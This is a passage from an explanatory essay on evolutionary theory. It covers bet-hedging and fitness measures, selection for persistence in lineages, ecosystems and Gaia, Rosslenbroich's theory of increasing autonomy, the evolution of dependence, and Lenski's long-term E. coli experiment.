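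The more variable type can even be more likely to survive. Okabe and colleagues simulated shrinking populations of 100, comparing a steady hedger with a specialist whose geometric mean was slightly lower. More hedger populations survived over the first 30 generations, but after 40, more specialist populations had survived. A steadily shrinking population has little chance of recovery, while a variable one may get a run of good years. The differences were tiny and took a million simulations to detect, so the result matters more for theory than for most real species.

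Population size affects how far evolution favours growth over survival. In *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026) simulated organisms that inherit a probability of producing fast-growing offspring instead of persisters. Fast growers divided five times as quickly as persisters in good conditions and died ten times as quickly in harsh ones. Average growth was highest when about 80 per cent of offspring were fast growers, but the risk of extinction was lowest when nearly all were persisters. Populations limited to 100 individuals evolved a strategy between these two. Larger populations evolved closer to the strategy that maximised growth, because their risk of extinction became negligible.

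The simulations replaced each extinct population with a new one and counted every population for as long as it lasted. Some of the shift towards safety therefore comes from safer populations surviving longer, rather than from safer types outcompeting other types within a population. Xue and Leibler (2017), in *Bet-hedging against Demographic Fluctuations*, also separate growth from extinction risk, and find that a mixture of fast-growing and better-surviving types can achieve the greatest long-term abundance.

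Crowding also changes the right measure of fitness. In the model by Cuello and colleagues, competition limits each species' numbers, so the winning strategy has a long-run growth rate of zero. It wins because every rare mutant has a negative growth rate in its presence. Fitness in this model is therefore a mutant's growth rate among the current residents, which changes whenever the residents do. Autzen and Okasha report that even in a constant environment, the right measure can be either the rate of increase or lifetime offspring number, depending on which stage of life crowding affects.

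Autzen and Okasha conclude that no measure of fitness is correct in all circumstances. They recommend choosing the measure by working out which type could resist invasion in a given model. This keeps the optimisation account from being trivial, because biologists who picked the measure after seeing which type won could always find something that had been maximised. If they derive it beforehand from the mutation rate, the environment, the population size and the kind of crowding, as Cuello and colleagues did for desert plants, their prediction can be wrong. But biologists need to know all these conditions before they can name the measure, so they cannot predict whether a lineage will become a specialist or a generalist from the claim that evolution maximises fitness alone.

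## Selection for persistence in lineages and ecosystems

The boldest version of the robustness account replaces fitness with persistence. On this view, the living things around us are those that have lasted, and reproduction is only one way to last. If this is right, selection can act on things that never reproduce, such as a forest ecosystem or the whole biosphere.

### Lasting without offspring

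The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard used clonal plants to argue for this view. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, looks like a forest, but its trunks all grow from one root system and share one genotype. It covers about 40 hectares, and such plants can persist for thousands or tens of thousands of years (Arthur 2026, *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*). A biologist who counted only new groves would give a plant like this a fitness of zero, however well it was doing. Bouchard proposed comparing lineages by how long they persist, whether by reproducing or by growing.

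Biologists don't have to adopt this measure to account for Pando. New trunks sprout within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, so they can treat each trunk as an individual with offspring and apply ordinary natural selection to the trunks. Arthur concedes that Pando alone is no reason to abandon the standard theory.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette goes further than Bouchard. In *Outline of an existentialist theory of evolution*, an essay on his blog, he argues that evolution has no objective criterion except an organism's existence in its environment. He imagines a population of cells that live for ever and never reproduce, until one of them acquires the ability to divide. Its descendants multiply until food runs short. The shortage kills cells of both kinds, but only the dividing cells can replace their losses. If each shortage killed half of all cells, 1,000 non-dividing cells would be down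 to about one after ten shortages. Brette concludes only that the non-dividing cells cannot coexist with the dividing ones, not that the dividing cells are better.

He therefore compares evolution to a search for fixed points, which are states that stay the same once a process reaches them. He rejects the comparison with optimisation because displacement does not rank organisms. Suppose bacterium B poisons organism A, and a mutant, C, outgrows B but makes nothing that harms A. C displaces B and B displaces A, yet C and A can coexist. If evolution raised a single score, and a higher score always meant displacement, C would also displace A.

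Like the rock, paper, scissors example, this argument counts against the idea that some quantity rises through the whole history of life. It does not rule out local optima, and Brette expects organisms to use scarce resources about as efficiently as small changes allow. But his thought experiment also poses a problem for the slogan that whatever lasts remains, because the cells that could have lasted longest died out.

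*Stability-based sorting* (Toman and Flegr, 2017) avoids this difficulty by separating two kinds of stability. A thing has high static stability if it takes a long time to perish or turn into something else. A thing that copies itself has high dynamic stability if it makes copies much faster than they perish. Brette's undying cells had more static stability, and his dividing cells had more dynamic stability. Toman and Flegr treat natural selection as competition for dynamic stability. They use "stability-based sorting" only for the effects of static stability, which they find everywhere, from snowflakes to religions.

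### Sorting a set that does not reproduce

A small example shows what static stability can do alone. Take 1,000 isolated lakes, each with its own ecosystem. No ecosystem spreads to another lake, and none changes except by collapsing. In any century, a fragile ecosystem has a 50 per cent risk of collapse, an average one 10 per cent and a sturdy one 1 per cent. The expected numbers are:

| Centuries | Fragile | Average | Sturdy | Mean risk of collapse per century |
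|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 33.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 90 | 6.0% |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 61 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 1.0% |

The mean risk falls to about a thirtieth of its starting value, although no surviving ecosystem has changed. The Price equation covers this case if we count each survivor as its own single, identical offspring. The mean chance of survival then rises each century by the variance in that chance divided by its mean. In the first century, this is 0.043/0.669, or about 6.5 percentage points.

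The same formula explains why sorting stops. After 100 centuries almost every remaining ecosystem is sturdy, so no variance is left and the risk stays at 1 per cent. The ecosystems keep collapsing, and about 13 are left after 200 centuries.

New arrivals prevent this shrinkage but restart the improvement only temporarily. Toman and Flegr give the example of a snowstorm, which keeps adding unstable flakes to the snow on the ground. If 100 new ecosystems with the original mix appeared every century, the total would settle at 1,420, of which 70 per cent would be sturdy, compared with 10 per cent of the newcomers. The proportions would then stay fixed, because the newcomers would be no sturdier than before.

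### Why sorting alone cannot build an eye

Most philosophers of biology accept that this kind of sorting happens but think it unimportant. Okasha calls it weak evolution by natural selection and doubts that it can produce interesting adaptations. Godfrey-Smith calls it a "low-powered Darwinian process".

Their case rests on copying, which makes each success the starting point for the next. Suppose a complex trait needs five changes, and each arises in one system in a thousand before that system collapses. Without copying, only one system in a thousand million million acquires all five. In a population of 10,000 reproducing organisms, about ten acquire the first change in a generation. If the descendants of one of them take over, the whole population carries that change, and about ten of its members then acquire the second.

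Toman and Flegr think it very unlikely that sorting by persistence alone could produce a camera-like eye, and they limit it to traits that need one or two changes. Instead, they argue, it determines how long traits last after natural selection has produced them for other reasons. Sex is their main example. Reproducing without a partner often has a large short-term advantage, but they argue that asexual species adapt too completely to temporary conditions, lose their genetic variety and die out when conditions change back. Species that cannot easily give up sex therefore accumulate. In mammals, genomic imprinting makes sex hard to give up because some genes work only when they come from the mother and others only when they come from the father. On their account, imprinting evolved for some other purpose and then protected sex from short-term selection. The explanation depends on asexual lineages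 dying out faster than new ones arise.

The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle argues that selection for survival can explain more if systems change while they persist. Natural selection within a system produces new traits, some of which happen to help the whole system survive. Many bacteria, for instance, take up genes from other species. This ability may have begun with selfish genetic elements that spread between cells, but it also helps bacterial communities cope with sudden stress. Doolittle (2016) applies similar reasoning to clades (an ancestral species and all its descendants) and argues that selection among clades can maintain traits that belong to the clade as a whole.

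The lakes show that continued change keeps supplying variety for the sorting to act on. If 1,000 ecosystems each start with a 10 per cent risk of being lost per century, and undirected change makes 100 of them sturdy and 100 fragile, about 46 per cent of the survivors after 20 centuries are sturdy. But only 179 of the 1,000 ecosystems are left by then, and nobody could have predicted which ones would become sturdy. This is a serious limitation for a system that exists only once, like the Earth.

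### Whole planets

In the 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable despite a brightening Sun, volcanic activity and meteorites. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that natural selection could not have produced such regulation, because there is only one Earth and it does not reproduce.

Lenton, Daines and colleagues reply in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* that repetition over time can partly take the place of a population. They base this on the homeostat, a machine that the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s from four bomb navigation devices. Whenever one of its four main variables left a set range, the homeostat rewired itself at random, and kept doing so until it reached a stable arrangement.

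On Earth, newly evolved ways of life would play the role of the rewiring. Some have side effects that make the climate or the oceans worse for life, and a few might make the planet nearly uninhabitable, perhaps by freezing almost all of it. Survivors in small refuges would then start again. An arrangement that happens to stabilise the environment lasts until another innovation or an outside shock upsets it. Lenton and colleagues call this process sequential selection.

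Suppose that only one arrangement in a hundred is stable, but that a stable one lasts a thousand times as long as any other. A planet that switched to a new random arrangement each time one failed would spend 91 per cent of its time in stable ones. This process would not improve the stable arrangements, so Lenton and colleagues call it "satisficing rather than optimising". Life might also die out before a stable arrangement arises. If every failure had a 10 per cent chance of killing all life, only about 9 per cent of planets would ever reach a stable arrangement. In one simulation that Lenton and colleagues describe, communities typically regained stability 10 to 30 times before a global extinction.

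Luck is therefore a rival explanation. Observers can evolve only on a planet that stays habitable for long enough, so people would find that their planet had been stable whether such planets are common or extremely rare. Lenton and colleagues accept that this bias must be taken into account and add that it could also explain why the Earth's history seems to progress towards conditions that suit complex life.

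Philosophers disagree about whether any of this counts as Darwinian. Bourrat, in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia*, uses the Price equation to argue that it can, provided that selection acts on parts of the biosphere, such as ecosystems, and that evolution without reproduction counts. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, think critics of Gaia are misdirected, because the Earth could be an organism without belonging to a population of reproducing planets. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, criticise Doolittle's efforts to fit Gaia into a Darwinian framework and suggest what else a modern theory should include. How "Darwinian" and "organism" are defined matters less than whether a system that exists only once can accumulate improvements.

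### Cumulative selection

Arthur argues that it can if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each new state lasts about as long as recent ones did. A change that makes the system less persistent is then soon followed by another, while a change that makes it more persistent stays for longer.

He illustrates this with a single lock that has no offspring. It has 23 wheels of 26 letters each, and the target is a phrase Dawkins made famous, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Spinning all the wheels once a second until they happened to match the phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel instead stops once it shows the right letter, and the letters have to match from left to right, the expected number of spins is 23 × 26 − 22 = 576, which takes less than ten minutes. If they can match in any order, about 96 spins are enough.

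This refutes the claim that step-by-step improvement logically requires reproduction. It is much weaker evidence about ecosystems, because the improvement depends almost entirely on the rule that stops correct wheels. Arthur's model also allows correct wheels to slip. Suppose the wheels can become correct in any order, and a correct wheel spins again with probability ν. In the long run, each wheel is correct a fraction 1/(1 + 25ν) of the time. If ν is 0.1 per cent, the whole phrase is in place 57 per cent of the time. If ν is 4 per cent, each wheel is correct half the time, and the whole phrase appears in only about one spin in 8 million. An ecosystem therefore needs something that protects its useful features much better than its harmful ones, and the three conditions don't specify what that is.

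A lone planet also has to survive the whole search, whereas a population can lose most of its members and carry on. Even a small risk of a fatal change at each step adds up. A lock with a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each spin would survive 576 spins only about three times in a thousand.

Arthur sorts a range of cases by his conditions:

| Case | Cumulative selection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
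| Gravel passing through finer and finer sieves | No | No new variation arises |
| Survivors of a fixed set of species | No | No new variation arises |
| Genetic drift | No | The variants do not differ in persistence |
| A biosphere that starts afresh after each collapse | No | The new state does not resemble the old one |
| A population under natural selection | Yes | Reproduction carries traits forward |
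| The shape of Pando | Yes | New trunks grow near old ones |
| The number of species in a clade | Yes | Speciation changes it, and diverse clades probably last longer |
| An ecosystem with a steady trickle of migrants | Yes | Each migrant alters its resilience only slightly |
| A biosphere that keeps some species and nutrient cycles through each collapse | Yes | The new state resembles the old one |

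The lakes with unchanging ecosystems are in the same category as the gravel. Arthur also includes stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, although its changes are not purely random.

One of Arthur's cases meets his conditions but not Lewontin's. In a model of animals and their gut microbes, hosts with more helpful microbes reproduce more, but all the microbes enter a shared pool from which young hosts draw at random. Offspring therefore resemble their parents no more than they resemble other adults, so the model does not meet Lewontin's requirement of heredity. The average number of microbes per host still carries over from one generation to the next. Arthur's category is therefore wider than natural selection. It does not include every kind of change, as the cases in the top half of the table show.

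He also uses the lock to argue against luck as an explanation of Gaia. With one random guess per planet, a trillion planets could be expected to match a string of only about eight letters, because the matchable length grows with the logarithm of the number of guesses. This would be enough to reject luck if planetary regulation were a single intricate target. But Arthur admits that there may be many regulating states, and if they are common enough, luck might be enough to explain Gaia.

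A harder problem concerns his definition of persistence. To show that natural selection is a special case, he measures persistence as the time that a population takes to move a small distance ε away from its current gene frequency *p*. If an advantageous variant has an edge of *s*, this time is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\epsilon}{s\,p(1-p)}$$

With *s* at 0.1, the variant takes about 7 generations to rise from 1 to 2 per cent or from 98 to 99 per cent, but only 0.4 generations to rise from 50 to 51 per cent. By this measure, a population in which almost everyone has the worse variant is as persistent as one in which almost everyone has the better one. The two populations differ in the direction of change, which depends on fitness, so this measure of persistence can't replace fitness.

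### Whether lineages become harder to extinguish

If sorting for persistence has shaped the history of life, today's lineages should be harder to extinguish than those of the distant past. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published evidence that seemed to count against this. For many groups of organisms, he plotted how many genera or families lasted at least a given time. If a group loses a constant share λ of its members per million years, the fraction that survives to age *t* is

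$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Van Valen's plots were roughly straight, so within each group an old lineage seemed as likely to die out as a young one. He explained this law of constant extinction with what he called the Red Queen hypothesis: a lineage keeps adapting, but so do its competitors, predators and parasites, so it never gets any safer.

Nine years later the palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that the background rate of extinction among marine animals, which excludes mass extinctions, had fallen from about 4.6 families per million years in the early Cambrian to about 2.0 today. If the rate fell steadily over some 540 million years, roughly 700 fewer families would have been lost than if the early rate had continued. Raup and Sepkoski regarded the fall as consistent with improving fitness, so defenders of the optimisation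 account can also cite it.

The two findings are compatible because extinction risk can be independent of a lineage's age, as Van Valen's law holds, and still fall over geological time. In the first lake example, each ecosystem's risk was constant, but the mean risk fell because the fragile ones disappeared. In 1994, Norman Gilinsky proposed a similar explanation for the marine record, in which groups with rapid turnover of families died out and left those with slower turnover. This would be sorting for persistence without any lineage becoming less prone to extinction.

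The figures also have other explanations. Karl Flessa and David Jablonski pointed out in 1985 that families may have come to contain more species over time, and a family survives as long as any of its species does. If each species has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying out in some period, a family with one species has a 50 per cent risk of extinction and a family with five has a risk of about 3 per cent. Palaeontologists also know the living fauna far better than any fossil one, so gaps in the fossil record can make an ancient family look extinct but not one that still has living members.

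Seth Finnegan, Jonathan Payne and Steve Wang re-examined Van Valen's law in 2008 and found that older marine genera were less likely to die out than younger ones in most periods. The difference remained after they accounted for how many species a genus had and how widely it had spread. However, the difference was mainly among the youngest genera, and they could not exclude biases in sampling and classification. Toman and Flegr cite several studies of falling extinction rates, and others that found falling speciation rates and a build-up of long-lived genera. Together, these studies make it plausible that short-lived groups have given way to long-lived ones, but they give much weaker support to Doolittle's claim that systems become more persistent the longer they survive.

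### Whether the persistence view can be wrong

Critics can object that "what persists, persists" is true by definition and explains nothing. Darwinians have faced a similar charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that the fittest survive leaves open what fitness is and how to tell when a trait enhances it. *A Virtue Made of Necessity* (Toman and Flegr, 2018) admits that sorting is a "rather trivial" phenomenon but considers it fundamentally important.

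The lake example shows how a truism can have nontrivial consequences. Anyone who measured the risks beforehand could make a testable prediction of how quickly the mean risk would fall and where it would stop. As with fitness, biologists have to choose the measure before they know the result, because calling ecosystems persistent after seeing which ones survived predicts nothing.

In *Macroevolutionary Freezing and the Janusian Nature of Evolvability*, Toman and Flegr (2018) predict that traits that are hard to change should accumulate in a lineage, because easily changed traits come and go. Old lineages should therefore gradually lose their ability to produce major novelties. As evidence, they cite a study of trilobites, extinct sea animals with jointed bodies. The share of species whose members varied in at least one recorded trait fell from 75 per cent in the middle Cambrian to 8 per cent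 in the late Cambrian, rose to 40 per cent in the early Ordovician and then declined to zero by the middle Devonian. The overall decline fits the prediction, but the early Ordovician rise does not fit an irreversible process. Toman and Flegr allow for occasional "thawing", which makes the prediction harder to refute.

They also say that freezing accompanies the general fall in extinction rates and explains why some lineages survive a mass extinction only to die out soon afterwards. Because these patterns are opposites, extinction rates can't test the theory unless it specifies in advance which lineages freezing will protect and which it will doom. Their claim about sex is easier to disprove, since it would be wrong if asexual species in changeable environments lasted as long as their sexual relatives.

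Lenton and colleagues propose a test of Gaia that does not depend on the Earth's history. If life tends to stabilise its planet, inhabited planets should on average be older than if life had no effect or made conditions worse. Astronomers may be able to look for signs of life on many planets in the coming decades. Before they can use the ages of inhabited planets as evidence, they will need an estimate of the ages to expect if life had no effect.

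## Whether evolution makes organisms less dependent on their environments

Rosslenbroich (2009) proposes in *The theory of increasing autonomy in evolution* that the major innovations in animal evolution have repeatedly made individual organisms more autonomous. This claim is about individuals, not about how long their lineages last. The history of animals offers plenty of support for it, but also includes many organisms that have lost abilities their ancestors had and now depend on their surroundings to make up for the loss.

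### Rosslenbroich's definition

Rosslenbroich uses "autonomy" to mean less direct influence from the environment and more internal regulation and flexibility. He stresses that autonomy is always relative. An organism that exchanged nothing with its surroundings would starve, and even the simplest cell membrane has to let some substances through.

The definition covers how an organism deals with its surroundings and also how it organises itself internally. In Rosslenbroich (2014), in *The Concept of Biological Autonomy*, a tougher skin or a new pair of wings mainly changes the former, and better control of the body fluids mainly changes the latter. He lists five elements that can raise autonomy, alone or in combination:

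| Element | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | A boundary keeps the surroundings out and controls what crosses it | Cell membranes, shells, feathers |
| Size | A larger body has less surface for its volume, so its internal state changes more slowly | Large animals compared with small ones |
| Internalisation | Structures or functions move inside the body | Lungs, guts, pregnancy |
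| Homeostasis | Regulation keeps internal conditions steady | Kidneys, control of body temperature |
| Flexibility | The organism can respond to a situation in more ways | Movement, learning, play |

The effect of size follows from geometry. A sphere with diameter *d* has a surface-to-volume ratio of 6/*d*. A bacterium one micrometre wide therefore has 20 times as much surface relative to its volume as a cell 20 micrometres wide.

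The elements can work against each other. A clam's heavy shell separates it from the sea but makes it slow. Rosslenbroich suggests that large dinosaurs may have kept their temperature steady through their bulk, but moved somewhat less easily as a result.

Autonomy differs from robustness, as worms that tolerate changing salinity show. But Rosslenbroich treats robustness as partly a precondition for autonomy and partly a component of it.

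### From complex cells to warm blood

Bacteria release digestive enzymes into their surroundings and absorb the dissolved food. Eukaryotic cells, the larger cells that make up animals, plants and fungi, can engulf food and digest it inside. The biochemist Christian de Duve thought this change freed cells from having to live in their food and let them hunt. Eukaryotic cells also keep their DNA in a nucleus, exchange far fewer genes with their neighbours, and contain mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria. Rosslenbroich sees internalisation, greater size and more flexible movement in this transition.

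In multicellular animals, the cells produce much of their own environment. A sponge still pumps seawater past its cells, but an insect bathes its organs in a fluid it makes itself, and vertebrates circulate blood through closed vessels. These fluids are the internal environment that Bernard described. Outer layers such as skin separate them from the surroundings, and organs such as kidneys regulate their composition.

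Life on land is the most common example of emancipation from the environment and also the most disputed. The evolutionary biologists Theodosius Dobzhansky and George Gaylord Simpson objected that land animals had merely exchanged dependence on water for dependence on land. Rosslenbroich replies that land animals carry their own "pond" inside them, so their cells stay wet in air that would otherwise kill them. This is a good answer for cells, but it doesn't refute the objection about whole animals, since a cow is no better at living in the sea than a cod is at living on land.

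Reproduction became independent of open water in stages. Most amphibians still need moist surroundings to breed, while a reptile's egg encloses the embryo in its own fluid. In most mammals, the embryo develops inside the mother. Holdrege (2014), in *Evolution as a Movement Toward Autonomy*, points out that many fishes and reptiles also bear live young, and that some fishes have structures like a placenta. He takes this as a tendency that appears throughout the animal kingdom in partial and distinct forms. He also notes that Rosslenbroich (2014), in *On the Origin of Autonomy*, leaves out plants, which make up most of the living matter on Earth. The evidence therefore concerns animals more than evolution as a whole.

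Birds and mammals evolved warm-bloodedness separately. A reptile can sustain intense exercise for only about two to five minutes, because most of the energy comes from reactions that do not use oxygen, and it may then need hours to recover. Warm-blooded animals can stay active for much longer and in colder weather. According to Rosslenbroich, becoming warm-blooded required larger lungs, a stronger heart and more mitochondrial membrane, among other things.

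Rosslenbroich reports that warm-blooded animals typically use five to ten times as much energy at rest as cold-blooded animals of the same size. Part of this difference arises because metabolism is slower in colder bodies, so *Allometries of Maximum Growth Rate versus Body Mass at Maximum Growth* compares mammals with reptiles at 36°C. Mammals still used about three times as much energy at a body weight of 100 kg and nine times as much at 1 g. For animals living in the wild, the ratios were 4 and 25.

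*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives averages for 50 vertebrate species equivalent to about 0.9 watts per kilogram for reptiles, 5.6 for mammals and 7.8 for birds. These averages mix animals of different sizes, so they are less useful for direct comparison.

Mammals depend less than reptiles on the temperature around them but more on a regular supply of food. A store of energy that lasted a 100 kg reptile 100 days would last a mammal of the same weight 25 days. If both animals weighed 1 gram, a store that lasted the reptile 100 days would last the mammal only four. Rosslenbroich acknowledges this new dependency but argues that the gain in flexibility outweighs it, though he gives no scale for comparing the two.

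Biologists also disagree about why warm-bloodedness evolved. Some think selection favoured a stable body temperature itself, while others think it favoured stamina or better care of the young. If stamina was the advantage, independence from the weather may have been a by-product.

Rosslenbroich says that the increase in autonomy is not continuous or linear, and that different lineages became more autonomous in different ways. He expects losses of autonomy in parasites, which rely on their host's regulation instead of their own, and in species that adapt closely to one special environment. He also wonders whether flightless birds lost autonomy or exchanged one form of it for another, since ostriches gained speed on the ground and penguins gained speed in the water.

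He presents increasing autonomy as a pattern in evolution, not a force that drives it. He considers this pattern compatible with natural selection because buffering against the environment can make an organism fitter. Unlike Huxley, he does not rank animals along a line that leads to humans, and he credits insects and octopuses with high autonomy.

However, he examines transitions that biologists already regard as major, most of which produced larger or more elaborate animals. An increase in autonomy in these cases does not show whether gains in autonomy outnumber losses across all lineages.

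### Whether autonomy can be measured

Counting gains and losses requires a way to tell which of two organisms is more autonomous. In principle, this is easy for a single variable. Suppose the salt content of the water rises by 10 grams per litre and that of an animal's blood rises by 1 gram per litre. The ratio of internal to external change is 0.1. An animal whose blood changed as much as the water would have a ratio of 1, and a perfect regulator would have a ratio of 0.

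Comparing animals is harder when more than one variable is involved. Suppose animal A has a ratio of 0.1 for salt and 1.0 for temperature, while animal B has 0.6 for salt and 0.3 for temperature, where a lower ratio means better regulation. If both variables count equally, B is the better regulator, with an average of 0.45 to A's 0.55. If salt counts twice as much as temperature, A is better, with 0.40 to B's 0.50. The definition of autonomy doesn't set these weights, and choosing them would be even harder if behaviour or reproduction were included.

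Arnellos (2015), in *Biological Autonomy*, reviews Rosslenbroich's book and welcomes its emphasis on the organism as the subject of evolution. But he argues that the account needs a more precise concept of autonomy and discusses six problems with putting it into practice. McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, considers autonomy useful for speculation but says biologists must find a way to measure it before they can test hypotheses about it.

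Biologists can test claims about individual elements of autonomy, such as body size or temperature control, but not yet the claim that autonomy has increased overall, because weighting the elements differently could give opposite answers.

### How a maximum can rise without a push

Even a good measure would not show what caused a trend. Suppose 1,000 lineages all start with the lowest possible score for some trait. At every step, each lineage is equally likely to move up or down one point, except that a lineage at the lowest score stays there instead of moving down.

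The highest score will be about 34 after 100 steps and about 68 after 400. The average will also rise, from about 7 to about 15. Nothing favours a higher score, but the lineages can spread in only one direction. Biologists call this a passive trend. In a driven trend, increases are more likely than decreases even among lineages far from the lower limit.

The two produce different patterns. In the passive example, about 24 per cent of lineages are still within five points of the minimum after 400 steps. If each lineage instead had a 55 per cent chance of moving up, only about 1 per cent would be that close. Researchers can also count increases and decreases in lineages well above the minimum.

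McShea applies this distinction to hierarchy, the number of levels of parts within an organism. Bacteria appeared about 3.5 billion years ago. The first eukaryotic cells arose from associations of bacteria about 2 billion years ago, followed by multicellular individuals about 600 million years ago and colonies of such individuals about 480 million years ago. The maximum number of levels has risen, but in a 2007 study Jonathan Marcot and McShea found equal numbers of increases and decreases in hierarchy. This suggests a passive trend, in which life spread away from a lower limit set by bacteria.

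Other features give mixed results. The number of cell types in animals ranges from about 10 in sponges to about 200 in humans. The palaeontologist James Valentine and his colleagues argued that selection had favoured losses of cell types as often as gains. Driven increases occur, for example in how much crustaceans' limbs differ from one another, but the skulls of mammals' ancestors show a driven trend towards fewer bones.

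Brain size is closer to what Rosslenbroich has in mind, because larger brains often allow more flexible behaviour. He cites the neurobiologist Georg Striedter, who found that brain size relative to body size had risen and fallen many times in vertebrates, but had risen more often. This is some evidence for a bias towards larger brains, though it does not establish why they were useful. Brains also use a lot of energy. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy.

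### How selection removes abilities

Selection can also actively favour dependence. Suppose a gene lets a bacterium make a nutrient. Having the gene reduces growth by a fraction *c* in every generation, but prevents a loss of *b* whenever the nutrient is missing from the surroundings, which happens in a fraction *f* of generations. As a rough rule, selection keeps the gene only if

$$f b > c$$

If *c* is 0.1 per cent and *b* is 5 per cent, bacteria with the gene grow faster on average only when the nutrient is missing in more than 2 per cent of generations.

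Glen D'Souza and Christian Kost tested this in 2016 by growing populations of *E. coli* with a supply of amino acids. In fewer than 2,000 generations, almost all the populations contained mutants that had lost the ability to make one or more amino acids. The mutants outcompeted their ancestor when amino acids were present, so selection favoured the loss. Such mutants also appeared, though much less often, in populations that received no amino acids, where some lived on what neighbouring cells released.

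Bacteria that live inside other organisms have taken this much further. The figures below are approximate:

| Organism or part | Where it lives | DNA letters | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* K-12 | In guts, or alone in a laboratory flask | 4.6 million | 4,300 |
| *Prochlorococcus*, smallest types | In the open ocean, among other microbes | 1.7 million | 1,700 |
| *Buchnera* | Inside the cells of aphids | 640,000 | 600 |
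| *Nasuia* | Inside the cells of leafhoppers | 112,000 | 140 |
| Human mitochondrion | Inside human cells | 16,600 | 37 |

*Buchnera* is a relative of *E. coli* with only about a seventh as many genes. It has lost many that a bacterium needs to live alone but kept genes for making amino acids that aphids cannot get from plant sap, so the bacterium and the aphid depend on each other. Both selection for economy and genetic drift could explain the losses. Only a few *Buchnera* cells pass from a mother aphid to each of her young, which makes drift strong enough that it can remove even useful genes.

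An ancestor of monkeys, apes and humans lost the ability to make vitamin C about 60 million years ago. Guinea pigs and many bats lost it separately. Humans still carry a broken copy of the gene for GULO, the enzyme needed for the last step in making the vitamin. An animal that ate plenty of fruit and leaves would not have suffered from the mutation. Biologists do not know whether the loss was an advantage in our ancestors or merely did no harm and spread by drift. Either way, it left their descendants dependent on vitamin C from food, which became dangerous much later, when sailors without fresh food developed scurvy.

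Organisms can also come to depend on their neighbours, rather than on a host or a diet. In 2012, Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed the Black Queen hypothesis, named after the queen of spades, which players of Hearts try to avoid. Some useful functions are "leaky", meaning that they also benefit the neighbours of the organism that performs them. Selection can then favour neighbours that stop performing those functions themselves. *Prochlorococcus*, for instance, lacks an enzyme that destroys hydrogen peroxide, a poison that forms in seawater, and relies on other microbes to remove it.

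A simple model shows where this process stops. Suppose that making the enzyme reduces a cell's fitness from 1 to 0.95 and fully protects it. If a share *h* of cells make the enzyme, a cell without it has a fitness of 1 − 0.2(1 − *h*). When nearly all cells make it, those without it have a fitness close to 1 and spread. The two types are equally fit when *h* is 75 per cent, and the population stays there, with a quarter of the cells depending on the others.

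Mean fitness in this mixture is 0.95, the same as when every cell made the enzyme. The dependent cells had an advantage while they were rare but lost it as they spread. Selection has produced dependence without a lasting increase in mean fitness, so the example supports neither the claim that evolution builds independence nor the claim that it raises mean fitness.

McShea notes that the Black Queen hypothesis requires only selection on individual microbes. He adds that communities that divide metabolic work might also outcompete other communities, but this would be an additional process.

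### Dependence without an advantage

Dependence can also increase when selection does not favour it. The theory of constructive neutral evolution, which several molecular biologists developed in the 1990s, describes how this could happen.

Suppose protein A does its job alone, and protein B happens to stick to it. B makes no difference at first. But it holds A in shape, so some mutations that would have disabled A now do no harm. When A acquires one of these mutations, it can no longer work without B. Selection then preserves B, even though the pair only does what A once did alone.

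The process tends to run in one direction because there are many ways to become dependent and few ways to become independent again. Suppose A has ten positions where only one of the four DNA letters lets it work without B, but all four work equally well when B is present. If mutations between letters are equally likely, each position will have the letter needed for independence a quarter of the time in the long run. All ten will have it only (1/4)¹⁰ of the time, or about a millionth. A will therefore almost always depend on B, even though dependence was never an advantage.

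In 2012, Joseph Thornton's research group found evidence for a related process. A ring in one of the cell's proton pumps contains two types of protein in animals but three in fungi. The team reconstructed the ancestral proteins and found that one of them could replace two of the modern fungal ones. After the gene for it duplicated, each copy lost the ability to fit in some positions in the ring, so fungi needed both copies to build the same ring. The experiment is good evidence that mutual dependence can arise through loss, but it does not show how often that happens.

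McShea describes a broader principle that he and the philosopher Robert Brandon call the zero-force evolutionary law. Parts that start out identical tend to become different as they accumulate separate changes, unless selection or the way organisms develop prevents this. The changes can also be useful. Selection might shape a front tooth for chopping and a back tooth for grinding, which would make the row of teeth more varied even though nothing favoured variety itself. An increase in the number of different parts is therefore poor evidence that evolution was making the whole organism more independent.

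### Lenski's bacteria

In February 1988, the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from one strain. They live in flasks with a small amount of glucose at 37°C. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold. This takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100), so each population goes through roughly 2,400 generations a year. The populations had reached about 75,000 generations when the experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas in 2022. At that rate, they should since have passed 80,000.

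The team also freezes samples, so it can compare evolved bacteria directly with their ancestors, which is impossible for horses. It lets the two compete and calculates relative fitness by dividing the evolved bacteria's growth rate by their ancestor's. By 50,000 generations, relative fitness averaged about 1.7, meaning the evolved bacteria grew about 70 per cent faster.

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found that a power law described the gains well:

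$$w(t) = (1 + bt)^a$$

With *a* close to 0.1 and *b* close to 0.005, the formula gives a fitness of about 1.3 after 2,000 generations, 1.5 after 10,000 and 1.7 after 50,000. Under this formula, the gains shrink but never stop. A competing formula, in which fitness levels off, fitted the data less well and was worse at predicting later gains from earlier ones. Measurements up to 60,000 generations also supported the power law, though they cannot rule out a limit at some much later time.

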